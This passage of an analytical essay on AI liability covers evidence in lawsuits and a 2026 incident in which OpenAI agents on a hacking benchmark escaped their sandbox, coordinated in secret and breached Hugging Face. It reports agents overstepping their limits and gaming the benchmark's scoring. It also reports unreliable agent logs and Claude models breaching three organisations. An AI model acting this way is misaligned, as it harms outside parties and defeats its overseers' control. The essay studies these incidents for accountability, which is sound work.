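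The advertised rate would have been hard to prove. By the usual approximation, supporting it with 95% confidence requires about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. "Severe" must be defined in advance, and someone qualified must check every summary.

The settlement did not establish the true rate. The attorney general called Pieces' metrics "likely inaccurate", while the company denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure, Healthcare Dive reports. The company paid nothing, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, but it accepted stricter marketing requirements, including clear disclosures about its accuracy metrics (Holland & Knight, 2024). A hospital can use such disclosures to check whether the accuracy claim covers the work it wants the software to do.

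Outsiders are well placed to bring cases about public statements because the main exhibit is already public. In a 2026 complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General pleads the company's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else only "upon information and belief". The state can prove what OpenAI said without its help, but will probably need internal records to prove that the statements were false.

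### Simple prompts and contrived ones

Outsiders can also use model behaviour they have reproduced themselves as evidence. The Munich Regional Court accepted such evidence against OpenAI in a case decided on November 11, 2025. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would repeat large parts of well-known song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* gives the prompts, which were little more than requests for the text or the refrain of a named song.

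The court inferred from the outputs that the model contained the lyrics. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and both sides agreed that OpenAI had used them in training. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify the specific data in the model that contained the lyrics. The court rejected this, relying on research showing that models can memorise training data. The ruling matters well beyond copyright, because a claimant who had to locate the cause among a closed model's weights would almost always lose.

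The court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for producing the copies, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and run them. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* relays this reasoning from the court's press release. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people. The judgment was not final, and SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) predicted that it would go to a higher court.

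The boiler customer could use part of this argument. Her message was as ordinary as a request for a song's refrain, so neither company can reasonably blame her for the answer. But a page of matching lyrics is strong evidence after a single run, while it would take many runs to show that a short phrase like "take the battery out" is part of a pattern. OpenAI also ran ChatGPT itself, so the court did not have to consider whether a second company's instructions had shaped the reply.

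OpenAI has claimed that the New York Times "hacked" ChatGPT to manufacture its evidence. A tester might paste in the first half of an article and ask for the rest hundreds of times until the model continues it word for word. This would show that the model can reproduce the article, but not that ordinary readers use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper. OpenAI's objection therefore matters a great deal if the claimant has to prove how much business it lost, but not if it only has to prove that the model contains the text.

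The publishers told the court that they needed the 20 million conversations partly to answer this objection. If copying occurs once in a million conversations and the sample is random, they should find about 20 cases. If they find none, the true rate is probably below one in 6.7 million, which would support OpenAI's view that copying is rare in ordinary use. Because the logs can support either side's case, a developer that believes its critics contrived their prompts has a reason to want the logs examined.

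A claimant without access to logs can still weaken the objection. The expert in the boiler case should start with the customer's exact words, then use real questions from other customers.

### Whether silence pays

Pieces got into trouble because it published a number, and the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI because OpenAI had written down a commitment. Both cases give developers a reason to claim very little. If many did so, laws against misleading statements would make system cards less informative.

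There is some evidence that this happens. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that Anthropic did not use its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate, much less detailed document that defined levels of risk but did not bind the company to particular safeguards. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed this document, but would learn little from checking. Anthropic may have had other reasons for separating the two, but doing so kept its most specific promises out of the framework it was legally bound to follow.

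The good-faith exemption in SB 53 reduces the danger, because a developer that reports an honest estimate with its uncertainty has little to fear if the estimate turns out wrong. The law also prevents a large developer from leaving its risk assessments out of the report, but the developer can still summarise them in a few vague sentences.

The Product Liability Directive offers a better answer because a developer can be liable under it without having made any claims about its product. A company that publishes nothing must still supply a safe product, and if it withholds relevant evidence in court, the court presumes that the product is defective. A company that keeps quiet about a known danger also can't rely on warnings for protection, and according to the recitals, even a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

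A developer can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it supplied the product or while it controlled it. This defence depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. If an ordinary test would have revealed the problem, a company that never tested its model on household dangers can't use its own ignorance as a defence, whether or not that ignorance was deliberate.

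But a developer that withholds evidence faces these consequences only where the directive applies. Businesses get no presumption under it, nor do people who lose money through bad financial advice. The rules also do little about records that a company deleted before anyone complained. A developer can publish a vague model card, delete conversations after 30 days and keep no history of its filters without making a false statement or refusing a court's order.

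Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring developers to keep a dated history of snapshots, filters and routing rules. Under the directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, with an outer limit of ten years for most claims. Developers could keep the history that long without storing any customer conversations, so the privacy objection that OpenAI raised in New York would hardly apply.

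## What the evidence showed in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had turned off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had trained the models, chosen the settings and run the test on its own machines, so it was both developer and deployer. It also held most of the evidence that Hugging Face did not have.

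### From the first warnings to the reports

Most of the dates before July 16 come from the technical report that OpenAI published six weeks after the attack.

- **May 12 to 26:** Agents in OpenAI's training runs leave one another messages on an internal server, and some reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this activity.
- **June 26 and 27:** Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to that server. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop.
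- **July 5 to 7:** After an outage, OpenAI discovers the compromise, takes the server offline, makes repairs and resumes testing.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face locks them out on July 13.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **July 19 to 21:** OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects its agents to the attack on July 20 and says so publicly the next day.
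- **August 26:** OpenAI publishes its technical report, and three outside investigators publish theirs.

### Identifying the system that acted

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) could describe the intrusion in some detail because the company had more than 17,000 recorded events. The company still did not know which model had produced them, and thought it could be either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model that had no safeguards. A victim can therefore have a detailed record of an attack and not know whom to hold responsible.

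The two companies found the answer by comparing their records. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account in its own investigation. This match is strong evidence because neither company could have produced it alone. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server to OpenAI without help, but the server's name would not have shown which model was running or which safeguards were off.

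Hugging Face published a much fuller technical timeline on July 27, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By then it could attribute the attack to "a combination of OpenAI models". It had reconstructed about 17,600 actions from "the agent's logs on a code sandbox", as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Because the timeline drew partly on records the agents had left, it is not solely the victim's own log.

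OpenAI identified the main model as an internal research model it had never intended to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, but the agents ran it without the filters customers get. The agents' behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of what Sol's weights can produce than of what a customer's Sol would do. OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators did not check this claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their scope.

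Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said Astra, its next flagship, was not involved, and that incidents involving the British AI institute and the security firm Irregular were separate. However, OpenAI's technical report discloses that an unreleased model from Astra's family regained administrator access to an OpenAI server on July 19. That model had different later training, and the activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements can be true, but a company considering Astra would want to know both.

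### Three accounts of one attack

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on the agents' transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, a kind of evidence that Hugging Face lacked.

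| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | About 17,600 reconstructed actions | Internal systems, alerts and files the agents left | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message entries |
| What acted | Unknown on July 16; OpenAI models by July 27 | Mainly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | About 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack |
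| Damage | Access to some internal datasets and service credentials; no sign of tampering with public models | Code run on 41 production workers; four private code repositories downloaded | Outside their scope |
| Apparent motive | To steal the test's solutions | To solve the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Earlier warnings | Not in its records | Several, from May onward | Almost entirely outside their scope |

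The accounts differ most on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). This was a sensible inference from what the agents looked for in its systems. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded from the transcripts that the agents already had a way to get the answers and were more interested in the scoring.

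The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because most agents showed an interest in both the scoring and in finding solutions or other agents' records. An AI system labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. When it assigned each agent one main motive, it chose understanding the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. When it could assign several, it labelled 97 agents as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to inspect these labels in detail, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what caused its behaviour.

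Hugging Face suffered the same damage regardless of the agents' goal. The goal matters more for prevention, because hiding the solutions better might stop an agent that is only looking for answers but would do little to stop one that has learned to attack the scoring.

The two accounts differ on some details. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI reports 14. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so nobody had reconciled the two texts. They may only be using different definitions, but a lawyer relying on either number should ask how its author counted.

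### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI did not pay Wijk and colleagues but gave them free use of its models, and they estimated that they used about $400,000 in credits. OpenAI and the investigators had planned a single two-day visit, but the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. The table shows how much would have been missing if they had stopped after two days.

| Visit | What the investigators had | What they could conclude |
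|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message entries at first; about 200 more transcripts later, and all 1.2 million entries late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| August 5 and 6 | About 285 transcripts and the full set of messages | A better account, but OpenAI estimated that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity |
| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 transcripts in all | A nearly complete view of the chosen week, and a substantially revised report |

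Between the first two visits, the investigators told OpenAI that it could supply a broader set of data, or they could publish sooner and describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the earlier publication, saying that assembling the data would take substantially longer. It supplied most of what they needed after their second draft stated that the evidence was incomplete. Their willingness to state this in writing probably helped the investigation more than the original agreement had.

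OpenAI set the scope as June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives July 7 to 13, which is close in practice because virtually all the data came from July 7 or later. The activity in May and everything the agents did in OpenAI's systems after July 13 were out of scope.

The agreement also limited the investigators to seven questions. Six covered which models had acted, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had responded.

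OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the scope and general terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30 snippets, down from over 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

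The investigators could not run the internal model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had locked it away after the attack. They could therefore read what the model had done but not test whether it would do the same again, or whether a small change to its instructions would have prevented the attack.

Some of the agents' records were unreliable. A log is therefore weak evidence of what an agent did unless it is confirmed by a record the agent could not alter. Adding a tamper-evident seal afterwards would preserve any false entries already in the log.

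The investigators also had far more text than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Cotra told Axios that the researchers did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

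Hugging Face had avoided this problem by accident. Filters on commercial models blocked its attack records because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another developer, on its own machines. OpenAI could have let investigators do the same with a sample of its transcripts, without sending them to a rival. The investigators' reliance on Sol would be much less worrying if a model with no part in the attack had produced similar findings.

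### What the 95% figures measure

Accounts of the investigation often mention a figure of 95%, but Wijk and colleagues use figures near 95% for separate things.

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages do not measure each model's share of the damage. They also vary with which agents are counted. The internal model produced 1,074, or about 90%, of the 1,196 transcripts OpenAI found by searching for use of the agents' main message board.

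OpenAI also estimated that the message records it handed over contained at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on its server during the period. The investigators found this consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully. The estimate excludes messages the agents exchanged through outside services, but the investigators thought these messages were a small minority.

The investigators made their own estimate of how much of the message board activity their transcripts covered. They picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It found the action for 93 messages and linked six more to agents whose transcripts they held, which left one unexplained. The investigators concluded that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. With one failure in 100, the 95% confidence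 interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%, so the sample alone does not quite support "well over". Many of the transcripts also had gaps, and the investigators estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics objected that an inquiry on these terms was not truly independent. OpenAI chose the period, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and could remove passages before publication. It also decides whether the same people may investigate the next incident.

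The investigators largely accepted these facts. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they were "consciously aware" that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But they stand by their substantive conclusions, and say that OpenAI was forthcoming and invited them back twice, and that the exercise set a strong precedent. They had also seen more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more than most outside evaluators get.

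Their reply is convincing about the findings they published. OpenAI would hardly have invented the finding that hundreds of its agents joined the attack, or that agents often recognised they were exceeding their task and almost never stopped for that reason. The criticism is more serious when applied to the investigation's scope. Readers can allow for a redaction that the report mentions, but they cannot know what the investigators would have found about May or about OpenAI's management. By the assurance levels described earlier, the investigators had deep access to one part of the incident for a very short time.

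The report should count as good evidence of the agents' conduct from July 7 to 13. OpenAI cannot use it as independent confirmation that its safeguards were reasonable or its response adequate, because the investigators were not allowed to examine those questions.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had already argued for broader inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. The investigations would establish what happened, try to trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and judge whether the company's planned remedy would remove those causes.

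| Access METR wants | What the investigators had | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model | How often the behaviour recurs, and under which conditions |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Most of the activity from July 7 to 13 | The earlier warnings and later events |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Why staff let the June test continue, if the people who decided took part |
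| Searches of the training data | None | How often similar behaviour appeared during training |
| Versions trained without certain data | None | Which part of the training produced the behaviour |

The last two rows of the table matter most for OpenAI's responsibility. OpenAI reports that it trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that the agents were in training while earlier agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet through the same server. Training could have rewarded the habits that later caused harm. The dates fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that any sufficiently capable model would have behaved this way when given an impossible task.

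Researchers could compare the two explanations by training a version of the model without the suspect episodes and giving it the same test. They would need to do this in a sealed environment, and retraining a large model could be very expensive. Searching the training records for similar episodes would cost less and might be enough to show whether OpenAI had rewarded the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

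Locking the model away was a reasonable precaution. As long as OpenAI keeps the weights, someone could try to reproduce the incident if OpenAI allowed it. In the boiler case, permission would not have been enough if the developer had retired the snapshot.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's own technical report is the best evidence of what the company knew. A company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on, so the report's admissions of such warnings deserve more weight than the company's reassurances.

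OpenAI's staff had found agents exceeding their limits in May, on June 27 and on July 5. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

It also states that the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. If so, the question is why the people who had seen the messages did not tell those leaders. Whether a court treats a company as knowing what one of its teams knew depends on the applicable law. To judge whether the failure was negligent, a claimant would need the internal messages from May and June, which the outside investigation did not cover.

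OpenAI's best defence is that it acted in July. It repaired the weakness it had found, restricted the server and reported the fault to JFrog, which makes the server's software. The agents then used a different weakness that nobody had known about. This defence is limited because the danger went beyond one faulty program. OpenAI knew by July 5 that its agents were searching for ways around their restrictions, and repairing one weakness did not stop them from looking for others.

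The danger to Hugging Face in particular was also more foreseeable than it might seem. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and does not state when its staff first learned of the May activity. If they knew before July, it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody had imagined its agents using other people's accounts.

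METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. OpenAI was one of the four companies that gave METR access to their internal models for the report. The general danger was therefore public knowledge in the industry two months before the attack.

After July 20, OpenAI cut the test environment's outside connections, added stronger isolation and removed the vulnerable server. These measures suggest that OpenAI could have done more beforehand, although they also interrupted research that depended on network access. US federal courts generally do not admit such later measures as proof of negligence, but a claimant can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this.

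### Responsibility for a badly configured test

Several other parties had some causal role in the attack. JFrog's software had weaknesses, people had left credentials exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face had to fix two flaws in its data processing. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets were impossible tasks that its developers had included unintentionally. Wijk and colleagues concluded that an impossible task drives an agent to explore widely for ways to cheat.

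The defects in the ExploitGym benchmark help explain why the agents began to look for another way, but OpenAI was responsible for what they could reach when they did. The makers of ExploitGym took no part in running the test, and they did not choose the model, its safeguards or its network connections. In May, OpenAI had also accidentally given agents impossible tasks in its own training runs, with similar results.

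Hugging Face therefore has less of a many-hands problem than the boiler customer, because one company made most of the important decisions. But because Hugging Face is itself a company, it could not use the presumptions in Europe's new product liability rules and would have to rely on other law.

Responsibility is harder to divide when a developer hires someone else to run the test. Suppose a developer pays a security firm to test its agent against a fictional company, and the firm mistakenly leaves the test connected to the internet. The agent finds a real company with a similar name and breaks into its database. The developer and the firm then blame each other, because the firm left the connection open and the developer's model attacked a company outside the test.

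Both explanations could be correct. The connection made the attack possible, but it does not explain why the agent failed to stop when it reached a real company. A court would need the contract, the test's configuration on that day, and any warnings between the two firms. It would also need to know who was watching the test and who could stop it.

If the developer specified a sealed network and the contractor ignored that requirement, the contractor should bear much of the responsibility. The developer should bear more of it if it knew from earlier tests that the model tended to escape and did not tell the contractor. In common-law countries, a company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, though courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work. The company is still liable for its own negligence, which here could include failing to warn the contractor.

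The same reasoning applies to incidents that developers blame on configuration errors. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The error helps explain how the models reached real systems, but to assign responsibility, an investigator would still have to find out who wrote the configuration, who checked it, and why the earliest incidents went undisclosed for at least three months.

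Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents keep getting better at finding holes. If she is right, a developer that blames a contractor's mistake should also have to explain what it trained its model to do when faced with such a mistake.
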